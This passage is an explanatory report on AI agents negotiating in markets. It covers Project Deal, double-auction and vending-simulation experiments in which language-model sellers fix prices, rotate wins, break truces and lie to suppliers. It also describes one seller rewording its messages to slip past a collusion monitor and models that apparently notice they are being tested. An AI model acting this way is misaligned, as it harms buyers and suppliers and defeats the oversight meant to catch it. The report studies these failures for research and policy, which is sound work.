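# Collusion, Record Tampering and Flooding in Markets Where AI Agents Negotiate

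## How AI agents bargain and what can go wrong

A negotiating AI agent is software that makes, answers and accepts offers on behalf of a person or an organisation. Trading programs have long followed fixed rules, but agents built on language models can bargain in ordinary language over almost anything, from a used bicycle to the right to reproduce a novel, and can change their approach when the other side resists. When buyer and seller both use such agents, the agents can negotiate and close a deal without any person reading the messages.

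Three of the ways these markets can fail concern the bargaining itself. Agents may cooperate at the expense of someone outside their agreement, someone may falsify or misuse the shared record of past deals, or someone may send so many requests that nobody else can finish a negotiation.

### What a negotiating agent is

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which a large language model plans a step towards a goal, the software around it turns the plan into an action, and the outcome returns to the model as input for the next step. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. A negotiating agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and its actions include making and accepting offers.

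Principals differ in how much authority they give their agents. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, distinguishes "co-pilot" systems, where a human confirms each trade, from autonomous financial agents, which hold money or payment credentials and need no approval for each transaction. The difference matters because a person who confirms every purchase can still refuse an odd price.

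Verbs such as "negotiate" and "collude" normally describe human conduct. Reid and colleagues use them for patterns of behaviour and their effects, and make no claim about whether AI agents have human-like understanding or intent. The verbs are best read that way throughout this report.

### One deal from first post to handover

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which agents did all the bargaining. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, ran it in December 2025 for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and how. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. The market ran in Slack, a workplace messaging service, where the software looped through the agents at random and let each post an item, make an offer or close a deal.

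An employee named Rowan wanted a bicycle, and had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy. The deal went through these stages:

- **Discovery.** Rowan's agent posted a request for any kind of bike and mentioned a budget of up to $100. The agent of a colleague, Celine, answered that she had a folding bike, about ten years old and in need of some care.
- **Offer.** Celine's agent suggested around $75.
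- **Counter-offer.** Rowan's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and proposed $55. Celine's agent came back with $65.
- **Acceptance.** Rowan's agent took the $65.
- **Record.** In Project Deal the agents drew up each deal and confirmed the trade. The entry for another of Rowan's sales, a painted jack-o'-lantern, carried a date and both parties' names.
- **Settlement.** Money and goods change hands. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and for the one copy that counted, employees met to swap their things and received a gift card for $100 plus or minus what they had earned or spent.

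Other systems add more steps after the agents accept a deal. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, a set of rules for deals between agents on the Virtuals platform. Two agents negotiate until they produce a cryptographically signed proof of agreement. Payment and goods then go into escrow, a holding account that neither side controls. A separate evaluator agent judges whether the delivery meets the terms, and the escrow releases or returns the funds accordingly.

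"Negotiation layer" is a loose term, used here for the messages, rules and software through which agents exchange offers and reach binding terms, before payment or delivery. In Project Deal, the layer consisted of the Slack channels, the software that gave agents their turns, and the rule that an agent could close a deal without its principal's consent. It did not include the gift cards or the handover of the bicycle. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, the layer ends at the signed proof. The shared deal record, the common log of offers, trades and ratings that agents rely on, is a borderline case because agents write to it once terms are binding, and other agents may read it before they make their next offer.

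Who runs the layer also matters. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Anthropic governed every agent in Project Deal and could have stopped any of them, but no one has that control over agents on the open internet.

Free-form language lets agents negotiate over things nobody has specified in advance, such as a folding bike with a bad latch. But in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) argues that the unstructured messages agents need for general tasks also enable secret collusion and coordinated attacks. A form with a field for the price leaves far less room for a hidden message than a paragraph of free text.

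### How far agents already trade for people

The agents in the copy that counted made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. Participants rated individual deals as fair on average, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

In two of the four copies of the market, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic did not tell participants about this until afterwards. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the mean price was about $20. The folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling. Yet people gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness scores, 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant balanced. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no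 statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices those sellers had set.

No one in this market was trying to cheat, so it cannot show how often agents collude. Anthropic calls it a pilot with self-selected participants and a market that was not especially adversarial. But if people do not notice losing a few dollars to a better bargainer, they may not notice losing a few dollars to a cartel either, and a market that relies on complaints could take a long time to detect collusion.

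Payment between machines has moved into production faster than bargaining has. As of early 2026, Mao and colleagues found a live deployment of the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe wrote with Tempo, a blockchain for payments. They rated it the most mature of the agent payment systems they examined. x402, a similar protocol started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had early adopters. With x402, an agent requests data, the server replies that payment is required and gives machine-readable instructions, and the agent pays and asks again. This sequence includes no counter-offer, so while these services show that agents already settle purchases without a human signature, they provide little evidence of how well agents bargain.

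Some agents also appear to trade with little protection. According to a proposed standard for agent commerce, agents on the Virtuals platform made more than $3 million in transactions with each other without escrow or verification, though Mao and colleagues caution that nobody has audited the figure.

### How two sellers can harm a buyer

Suppose two sellers offer the same good, and supplying one unit would cost either of them 60. One buyer wants a single unit and values it at 100. Any price from 60 to 100 leaves neither the buyer nor the seller who makes the sale worse off, so the two have a gain of 40 to divide.

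If the sellers act independently, the buyer gets nearly all of the gain from the trade. A seller who asks 90 loses the sale to a rival who asks 89, who loses it to one who asks 88, and so on until the price is 60 or slightly above and nobody can go lower without a loss. This is the competitive price, the one a market reaches when every seller and buyer acts independently.

If the sellers' agents instead agree that neither will go below 100, the buyer can only pay 100 or go without. The sellers take the whole 40, say 20 each, and the buyer's gain falls from 40 to nothing. The buyer is a party to the purchase but the outside party to the sellers' agreement, because it bears the cost of that agreement without having taken part in it.

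The bloc might not get the price up to 100, because a buyer's agent with no rival seller to turn to can still threaten to leave. If the two sides split the difference, the price is 80, which is 20 above the competitive price. The threat's credibility depends partly on what the agent has revealed. Rowan's agent announced a $100 ceiling in its opening post, which is exactly what a bloc of bicycle sellers would have wanted to know.

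With one buyer, collusion only transfers money from the buyer to the sellers. Adding a second buyer, who values the good at 75, shows how collusion can also prevent a worthwhile sale. If the sellers can supply both buyers and must charge them the same price, the bloc earns 40 by selling one unit at 100 and only 30 by selling two at 75. It therefore charges 100, and the second buyer doesn't buy.

| | Price | Gain to buyer who values it at 100 | Gain to buyer who values it at 75 | Sellers' joint gain |
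|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 60 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Sellers act as a bloc | 100 | 0 | 0 (no purchase) | 40 |

Nobody gets the 15 that the second buyer would have gained. Sellers in the bloc also have a reason to undercut it. In the one-buyer case, a seller who secretly asks 99 earns 39 alone instead of half of 40.

Sellers' agents can arrive at the high price through explicit or tacit collusion. In explicit collusion, they exchange messages and agree on the price. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported a case in Vending-Bench, its simulation of a vending business, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted to itself that the coordination had worked. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) cites this case as evidence that collusion can arise from the pursuit of profit alone. In tacit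 collusion, the agents watch each other's quotes and decline to undercut them, without exchanging messages. Pricing experiments have produced tacit collusion even among fairly simple learning programs.

### Where cooperation turns into collusion

Collusion has no universal definition, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact. It usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and in most classic examples it also violates a law, a rule or an ethical standard. Secrecy and intent are poor tests for software, because private messages are a normal part of bargaining and it may be hard to ascribe intent to a pricing program. A definition based on effects and rules works better. By that definition, collusion is cooperation between agents that benefits them by harming an outside party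 or breaking the market's rules. A coalition is any group of agents that act together, whether or not they cause harm.

Many coalitions are beneficial. When the agents of three cafés pool their coffee orders, the supplier makes one delivery instead of three, and the cafés and the supplier can share the saving. Agents that adopt a common format for offers make fewer mistakes about quantities and delivery dates, which helps both buyers and sellers.

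Either arrangement can turn into collusion without any visible change in what the agents do. In a reversed version of the earlier example, one seller with a cost of 60 has a single unit, and two buyers each value it at 100. If the buyers bid against each other, they push the price to 100. If their agents bid together, they may get it for 60, and the seller receives 40 less. To an observer this looks just like the cafés' joint order. The difference is whether the lower price comes from a real saving or from the seller having no one else to sell to.

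Agreed standards raise the same problem when they involve price. Jurcys and Fenwick want markets in which writers' agents license texts to AI companies' agents. To protect weaker parties, they propose shared benchmark terms and clauses modelled on "most favoured nation" clauses, which promise a customer terms as good as anyone else gets. A benchmark would help a novelist who has no idea what a licence is worth, but if every licensor's agent can read it, they could all settle on that price. A most-favoured-nation clause discourages the undercutting that brought the price down to 60, because a seller who gives one customer a discount must extend it to others.

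The useful test of an arrangement among agents is to ask who outside it pays, and what they would have paid if its members had acted independently. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the costs and can calculate this. An observer of a real market who sees two sellers quote 80 does not know either seller's costs, and cannot tell from the quotes alone whether stock is scarce or the sellers are coordinating.

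Hammond and colleagues point out that agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. A shared model can be such a cause, and in Project Deal every agent, on both sides of every trade, ran on a Claude model. Two sellers who give the same model similar instructions may quote the same price without observing each other, and a buyer then pays as much as if the sellers had agreed on it.

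### Where each failure strikes

Collusion among sellers does harm at the offer and counter-offer stages, when their agents coordinate quotes that should be independent. It can begin as early as discovery, if the agents agree on which of them will answer which buyer.

Tampering with the record of past sales can distort later deals. A seller who enters false sales at 95 can make an asking price of 90 look like a bargain to any agent that checks past prices. The usual remedy is an audit trail, a log of who did what and when that others can check. Even an accurate record can be misused, since members of a cartel can use a public list of every rival's price to see who has undercut whom.

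Flooding disrupts the discovery and offer stages, before anything is binding. A party that sends thousands of requests, perhaps from many accounts, can crowd out genuine buyers or tie up stock it doesn't intend to buy. Project Deal's software left little room for this because agents had to take turns and each participant had only one agent. An open market doesn't make agents take turns unless someone builds that in.

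Hammond and colleagues classify failures between agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by how much the agents' objectives overlap. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. In one of their experiments, a model trained on American driving rules and another trained on Indian ones had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations because they yielded to different sides. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. It covers any outcome where one agent could have done better without another doing worse. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate even though people want them to compete.

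Most failed bargains count as conflict in this scheme, since the buyer and seller both want a deal but want different prices. Jurcys and Fenwick, however, describe a failed bargain that they call miscoordination. In their hypothetical example, an author's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, but the customer's agent leaves after two, so a sale that both sides would have welcomed never happens. Under Hammond and colleagues' stricter definition of miscoordination, this example is closer to conflict, though they allow that miscoordination can occur where goals are not quite identical.

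Price-fixing by sellers fits the collusion category, but tampering and flooding have no category of their own. Hammond and colleagues discuss denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, and coordinated abuse of rating systems under "multi-agent security". They treat multi-agent security as a risk factor, meaning a condition that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion. A corrupted record can lead to any of the three. Two agents of the same firm may act on different versions of it, a false bad rating may stop a good trade, and a cartel may use the record to police its members.

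Flooding can happen without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. They class this as conflict because self-interest is at odds with the common good. The user does not mean to harm the restaurants or other diners, but if enough people have such an assistant, nobody can book a table.

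## Sellers who can message each other in an auction

Explicit collusion depends on messages, so a researcher can let sellers message each other in some sessions but not in others and compare the results. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, with agents trading units of an unnamed heavy metal.

### Five sellers and five buyers

In a continuous double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks (the prices they would accept) whenever they like, and a trade happens when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. Stock exchanges use this format. Agrawal and colleagues ran a slower version with 30 rounds. In each round, five sellers and five buyers could each post, change or withdraw an offer for one lot. The software then matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price halfway between the two, so a bid of $94 and an ask of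 $92 led to a trade at $93.

Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. The study takes the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. In the earlier example, competition drove the price down to cost because one of the two sellers was bound to go without a sale. Here every seller can find a buyer in every round, so no seller has to undercut another, and any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market. The midpoint is a sensible convention, but a price slightly above it, such as $92, doesn't prove that the sellers colluded.

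The software also placed the first offers, with random bids between $80 and $85 and random asks between $95 and $100, so that one extreme opening offer could not skew a whole session. The sellers' asks therefore started above $90 before the sellers had done anything.

All ten traders ran on language models, which were GPT-4.1 in the basic version of the experiment. Each trader saw the current offers, the offers from the last five rounds and past trades. Each could also save one memory per round and rewrite a private "strategy scratchpad". When the channel was on, each seller could also send one message per round, which the other sellers received before they set their next ask. The prompt included no suggestions for how to use the channel.

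### What the measures can miss

Agrawal and colleagues looked for coordination between sellers and for prices above $90. To measure coordination, they had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's reasoning and notes for the round and rate coordination from 1 (very low or none) to 4 (very high). They left out the sellers' messages because they wanted to know how much the reasoning alone revealed.

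The separation was only partial. In one session, a seller's scratchpad, which the judge read, noted that messages among the sellers confirmed "a unified front". A channel therefore gives the judge more talk of coordination to find, whether or not that talk affects prices. The judge's instructions also covered strategies that a seller "considered or employed", so a seller that considered a pact and dropped it could still get a high score. Sellers would get a low score if their agreement left no trace in their reasoning.

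The researchers checked the judge's consistency by having GPT-4.1-mini score each of 500 randomly chosen rounds ten times. Agreement was almost perfect (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948, where 1 is complete agreement). But this only shows that the model's scores are repeatable, which is not very surprising at a setting that leaves little randomness in its answers. A judge that wrongly classified every patient seller as colluding would pass the same test. People would have to score a sample of rounds independently and compare their scores with the model's to find that kind of error.

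Trade prices can also be misleading evidence of collusion. Sellers may agree on a high price but fail to get it because buyers refuse, and trade prices will then look normal. Or each seller may independently decide to wait for a better bid, and prices will look collusive when nobody has colluded.

### What the channel changed

When sellers could message each other, the judge found significantly more coordination. Their average ask stayed above $90, and their asks moved closer together over the session. Without messaging, sellers stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds, although the judge still saw some cooperative tendencies in their reasoning. A separate experiment, Anthropic's pricing game, covers coordination without any messages.

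The prices that buyers actually paid are less conclusive.

| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Channel on | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 |
| Channel off | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 |
| Channel on, with oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 |
| Channel on, with pressure for profit | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 |
| Channel on, with both | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 |

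The channel raised the average price by $2.81, but the first two rows each cover ten sessions and their intervals overlap. The average price with the channel on is also almost exactly the competitive price. Trade prices alone would be weak evidence of a cartel.

The sellers who could message each other earned less profit than those who could not. A seller's profit on a lot is the price minus $80, so dividing the total profit by that margin gives a rough count of trades, about 43 with the channel and 79 without, out of a possible 150. By this estimate, the buyers lost more from trades that never happened than from higher prices, much like the second buyer in the earlier example.

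Collusion might still be profitable in a longer auction. Sellers who hold out for a high price lose sales early and hope to make up for them later, and 30 rounds leave little time for that. Towards the end, the sellers who could message each other were turning more of their high asks into profit. In trials of more than 50 rounds, the market stagnated once bids and asks had met, so a cartel that reached a high price might well have kept it.

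### Choice of model, oversight and pressure

In a second experiment, with the channel on and a mixture of buyers, Agrawal and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 sellers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers. The GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more and sold at $91.44 on average. The Claude sellers lowered their asks more readily to get a trade and averaged $88.63. A group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers averaged $89.37 and made the highest total profit, $638, though the intervals are too wide to rank the groups with any confidence. As a safeguard against sellers that act alike, mixing models lowered the average price a little here compared with using only GPT-4.1, and the sellers' total profit was no lower.

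In the oversight condition, the prompt warned sellers that a new system monitored their messages and that a seller caught colluding would lose its licence to trade. An overseer model then rated the sellers' messages in every round. If the overseer ever gave the top score, the software limited all sellers to five characters per message for the rest of the session and added a second warning. The average price was $86.24, clearly below the $90.52 without oversight.

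The cause of the price drop is unclear, because the condition combines a threat with the loss of the channel. Once the limit applied, the sellers had almost no channel, and the price was close to the $87.71 of sellers who never had one. Some still tried to coordinate in the few characters they had left. Before any limit applied, another seller planned a message that would sound out its rivals "without signaling collusion or price fixing". The warning seems to have changed that seller's wording more than its aim. Agents may also signal covertly in ordinary text, so a clean message log doesn't prove that sellers acted independently.

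Pressure from management had a much larger effect on prices. The researchers added a message from the company's chief executive stating that management tracked the average price of each seller's closed trades and that a seller without healthy margins would be "decommissioned". Prices rose to $96.26. In the tenth round of one such session, a seller held its ask at $96.77 although nobody had traded yet, and praised "coalition discipline" in its notes. Adding the overseer barely changed the price, which was $96.16.

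Part of this result comes from sellers doing what management asked. A seller scored on the average price of its closed trades has good reason to refuse every low bid, whatever its rivals do. Agrawal and colleagues raise the possibility that pressure made sellers more reluctant to cut prices without any collusion. The low number of trades in the pressure condition, only about 23, is consistent with this. So the $96 is strong evidence that a badly chosen target hurts buyers, but weaker evidence that pressure leads sellers to collude.

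### Rotation schemes, and a model that grades illegality

Lech Mazur's *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more models and much blunter behaviour. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. They submitted sealed offers, so nobody saw a rival's current price, and the software again set each price at the midpoint of a matched bid and ask. Buyers and sellers could message one another, privately if they wished.

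In many games the sellers agreed on minimum asks. A Grok 4 agent proposed that the first seller ask 67 and the other two 68. Other sellers agreed to take turns winning trades. In one case, a GPT-4o agent would ask 70 and its partner 71, so that the GPT-4o agent won the trade, and they would swap asks in the next round. Each seller gives up some sales but gets a better price on the rest, and neither has to worry that the other will undercut it. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent told the other sellers that together they had pushed the clearing price from 66 to 83.

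Mazur measured such conduct by having OpenAI's o3 read the logs for evidence of anti-competitive behaviour and score each agent for illegality out of 10. The share of games in which an agent scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 71% for DeepSeek R1, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.

These percentages are less reliable than the messages behind them. The judge was told to look for wrongdoing, and some of its findings are odd. It gave 10 out of 10 in a game where one of a DeepSeek R1 agent's proposals was a minimum ask of 66 against a stated cost of 65. That was an attempt to fix prices, but a floor one dollar above cost does not suggest great harm. In a set of games where sellers could not message other sellers and buyers could not message other buyers, the judge gave 9 to a Claude Opus 4 agent that agreed with a buyer to ask 40 against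 a bid of 64 and trade at 52. A buyer and a seller who agree on a price are usually just bargaining. Their agreement may break the rules of a sealed-bid auction, and it may shut out rivals, but it is not a sellers' cartel. Another agent got a 9 partly for arranging to sell to one buyer below its rivals' price floors, although competition authorities want cartel members to undercut each other in this way.

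o3 was both judge and contestant, and it scored 7 or more in 51% of its own games. Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models rate their own output more favourably than that of others. Their own judge came from the same family as GPT-4.1, but it found more coordination among GPT-4.1 sellers than among Claude sellers, so any favouritism would have made that difference smaller. The direction of any bias in o3's scores is unknown. Having competition lawyers grade a sample without knowing which model they were reading would help a good deal.

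### Cartels among vending machines

The 2025 auctions used models that their developers have since replaced several times. Andon Labs' vending simulations provide more recent evidence. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals but GPT-5.5 never did. Because five runs are very few, the company ran 24 more in other business simulations of its own. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The sample is still small, and if both models were equally prone to form cartels, chance alone would produce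 a gap this wide about one time in ten.

Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose deals. Even after accounting for this, Andon Labs found that the share of Fable 5's emails devoted to coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 still finished behind both rivals in the Arena.

The number of cartels is a poor guide to how long they lasted. In a later Arena series, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price the next day, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports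 that Opus 5 itself broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Customers probably lost less to these cartels than the number of agreements suggests.

The results also change quickly from one model to the next. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times across four games and never took part. The other two models in those games did not collude either. All three lied to suppliers, however, so they were not honest in general. Andon Labs counted a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up, which is a stricter test than o3's score for illegality. A similar test for cartels might require a proposal, an acceptance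 and prices that then followed the agreement.

### Whether the prompts invite it

No agent in these experiments was told to collude, but every setup allowed it. Agrawal and colleagues say they expected capable models to take a channel between sellers as an implicit nudge to collude. The sellers had a goal of maximum profit, a way to message their competitors and nothing else to discuss. Mazur's prompts went further and described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm, with risk checks left to another system. A person given that job description might also conclude that someone else was responsible for complying with competition law. The Arena prompt used to test Claude Mythos Preview, quoted in the online notes *Andon Labs*, threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

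The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because different models reacted so differently to the same ones. The prompts are also plausible, since companies do ask for maximum profit and an agent with an email account can write to a competitor. The experiments are best read as showing what may happen when a firm gives an agent a profit target without mentioning the law. They don't measure how often agents would collude at firms that take more care. Mazur did not test an explicit instruction to obey antitrust law, leaving that for future work, and the warning in the double auction failed when the chief executive's message appeared beside it. Penalties that software enforces may work better than a warning.

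Some of the agents could evidently identify price-fixing as potentially illegal. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar coordination. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a pricing pact that could pass as "market stabilization".

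The agents often knew they were in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. An agent may collude more freely because no real customer pays, or behave better because it expects someone to read the logs. A later model, Claude Fable 5.2, seems mostly to have become more cautious. It recalled the benchmark's paper, suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up, placed only small orders and bargained weakly, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, does not think the results should be dismissed for this reason. He argues in Inc. Russia that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can.

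## Sellers who set prices without talking to each other

As the earlier example showed, a seller in a price-fixing bloc can gain by secretly undercutting the others. If the sellers meet only once, nothing discourages this. If they meet every week and see each other's prices, undercutting this week may start a price war in which the seller loses its share of every later sale. That risk can sustain tacit collusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, notes that tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense.

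### When the threat of a price war is enough

The standard model is Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same good set their prices at the same time and every buyer goes to the cheapest. If the sellers have equal costs, competition brings the price down to cost.

Suppose that n such sellers instead charge a high price and split a joint profit of π equally in every round. Each seller weighs later profits by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit of profit due next round. A patient seller has a δ close to 1. Keeping to the high price is worth

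(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller who asks slightly less than the others takes the whole of π once. The others then drop their prices to cost for good, and it earns nothing more. It has no reason to undercut as long as

π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With the joint profit of 40 from the example, the condition works out as follows.

| Sellers | Each seller's profit per round | Profit from undercutting once | Lowest δ that holds the price | Highest interest rate per round |
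|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 3 | 13.3 | 40 | 2/3 | 50% |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 4/5 | 25% |

At a δ of 0.6, for instance, the arrangement is worth 20/0.4 = 50 to each of two sellers, which is more than the 40 from undercutting. With three sellers it is worth 33 to each, and with five it is worth 20, so they undercut. Adding a seller reduces everyone's share but doesn't change the 40 from undercutting.

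The rates in the last column are per round and apply when a seller discounts later profits only because it could earn interest on money it has now. If software changes prices every day, the relevant rate is one day's interest, which is far below 1%, so the condition would hold even for a hundred sellers. Impatience is therefore unlikely to stop pricing agents from colluding.

The obstacles more likely lie in the model's assumptions. Its sellers have identical goods, costs and discount factors, and they share the market equally. They see every price cut immediately, no new sellers enter, and nobody knows of a last round. The model also doesn't predict that sellers will collude, because charging cost in every round is an equilibrium too, meaning that no seller can gain by changing only its own price. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that theory offers little help in predicting which equilibrium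 an industry will reach. For pricing software, researchers can at least run the programs and observe what prices they set.

### Learning programs and petrol stations

The first programs they watched used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. A Q-learning seller keeps a table that scores each price it could charge, given the combination of prices charged in the last round. After each round, it moves the score of the price it chose towards the profit it made plus the discounted value of the highest score among its options for the next round. It usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random to explore.

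*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) traces the modern debate to a 2020 experiment by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. Two Q-learning sellers settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and both later returned to the high price, much like the threatened punishment in the model. Other economists doubt that this was coordination. A program that stops exploring too early may never discover that undercutting is profitable, and its high price then only looks collusive. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depended on the algorithm's design, particularly whether it also learned from the profits it would have made at other prices.

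Q-learning is also slow. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows Calvano and colleagues in treating a Q-learning seller as trained once its preferred prices have not changed for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need more than eleven years to get through that many rounds.

German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

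Adopting the software raised margins only at stations that had local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them adopted. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations with no rivals and stations that adopted alone should have gained too. The pattern fits weaker competition, though whether the programs punished price cuts or just stopped making them can't be determined from margins alone. An earlier working paper by Assad reported a 28% rise in two-station markets where both stations had adopted. The abstract of the published article gives no percentage, so the direction of the effect is safer to cite than its size.

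### Matching prices on a public board

Agents built on language models start with whatever their training text taught them about markets, so they don't need years of practice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale price each tried to maximise their own profit. Some groups had a private channel. In round 1 of one game, an agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

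Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. The agents could still see a public listings board, and they used it to match each other's prices to the penny.

Anthropic counts both results as collusion, but the matching prices are much weaker evidence of it than the agreed floors. Sellers with equal costs also charge the same price when they compete as hard as they can, because competition pushes all their prices down to cost. The harm depends on how far above cost the matching prices were, and Anthropic's account gives neither the price levels nor the number of games.

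Anthropic attributes the sellers' similar prices to conformity among agents that share a model. In one programming project, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Conformity can also ruin cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time. If conformity keeps prices together, collusion should be harder for sellers that differ from one another.

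### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of difference between sellers. Most of their sellers ran on an openly available 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. Each unit cost a seller $1. Demand followed a logit formula, under which a seller who charges slightly more than a rival loses some customers but not all. The competitive price for two sellers is therefore above cost, at $1.47. The monopoly price, which would maximise their joint profit, is $1.92. The agents did not know the formula, but they normally saw their own prices, sales and profits and their rival's prices for up to 100 past rounds.

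The prompt told each agent what discount factor to use. Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, charged an average of $1.80 over ten runs, 22% above the competitive price. Two agents with a discount factor of 0, for whom only the current round counted, charged $1.47. When one patient agent faced one impatient agent, the average was $1.62, or 10% above the competitive price. When both were patient but only one could see the other's past prices, the average was 7% above the competitive price.

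A small change to the earlier derivation shows the role of data. Suppose a seller's rival notices an undercut only with probability ρ. In the two-seller example, the lowest δ that sustains the high price becomes 1/(1 + ρ). This is 1/2 if the rival notices every cut and 2/3 if it notices half of them, the same increase that adding a third seller would cause. If the rival notices nothing, no δ below 1 is high enough.

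The agents did not follow this theory exactly. A seller with a δ of 0 should always undercut, and a seller who can't see its rival's prices can't threaten to retaliate against a price cut, yet in both conditions prices stayed somewhat above the competitive level. In one run with unequal data, for example, the agent without data settled on $1.60 and stayed there. The other agent first tried a higher price, saw that its rival never reacted, and then undercut it at $1.55. A price of $1.60 is well below $1.80 but still above the competitive level of $1.47.

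Differences in patience or data make collusion more fragile with some models than with others. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, over five runs per condition, two patient agents charged $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price. Unequal patience and unequal data again weakened coordination, cutting that premium to 36% and 42% respectively, but buyers still paid more than they had to two equally patient agents on the smaller model used in the earlier tests. An instruction to avoid tacit collusion had a much larger effect, lowering the price charged by GPT-5-mini's patient pair to $1.04. The researchers doubt that firms would have much reason to add such an instruction, or that an authority could check whether they had.

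### What happens with more sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They compared every average price with $1.47, but that is the competitive price for two sellers. Lee, using the same demand formula and numbers, calculates a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers. Solving the formula for three and five sellers gives $1.37 and $1.31.

| Sellers | Average price | Lift over $1.47, as reported | Competitive price for that many sellers | Lift over that price | Rounds until prices passed the test |
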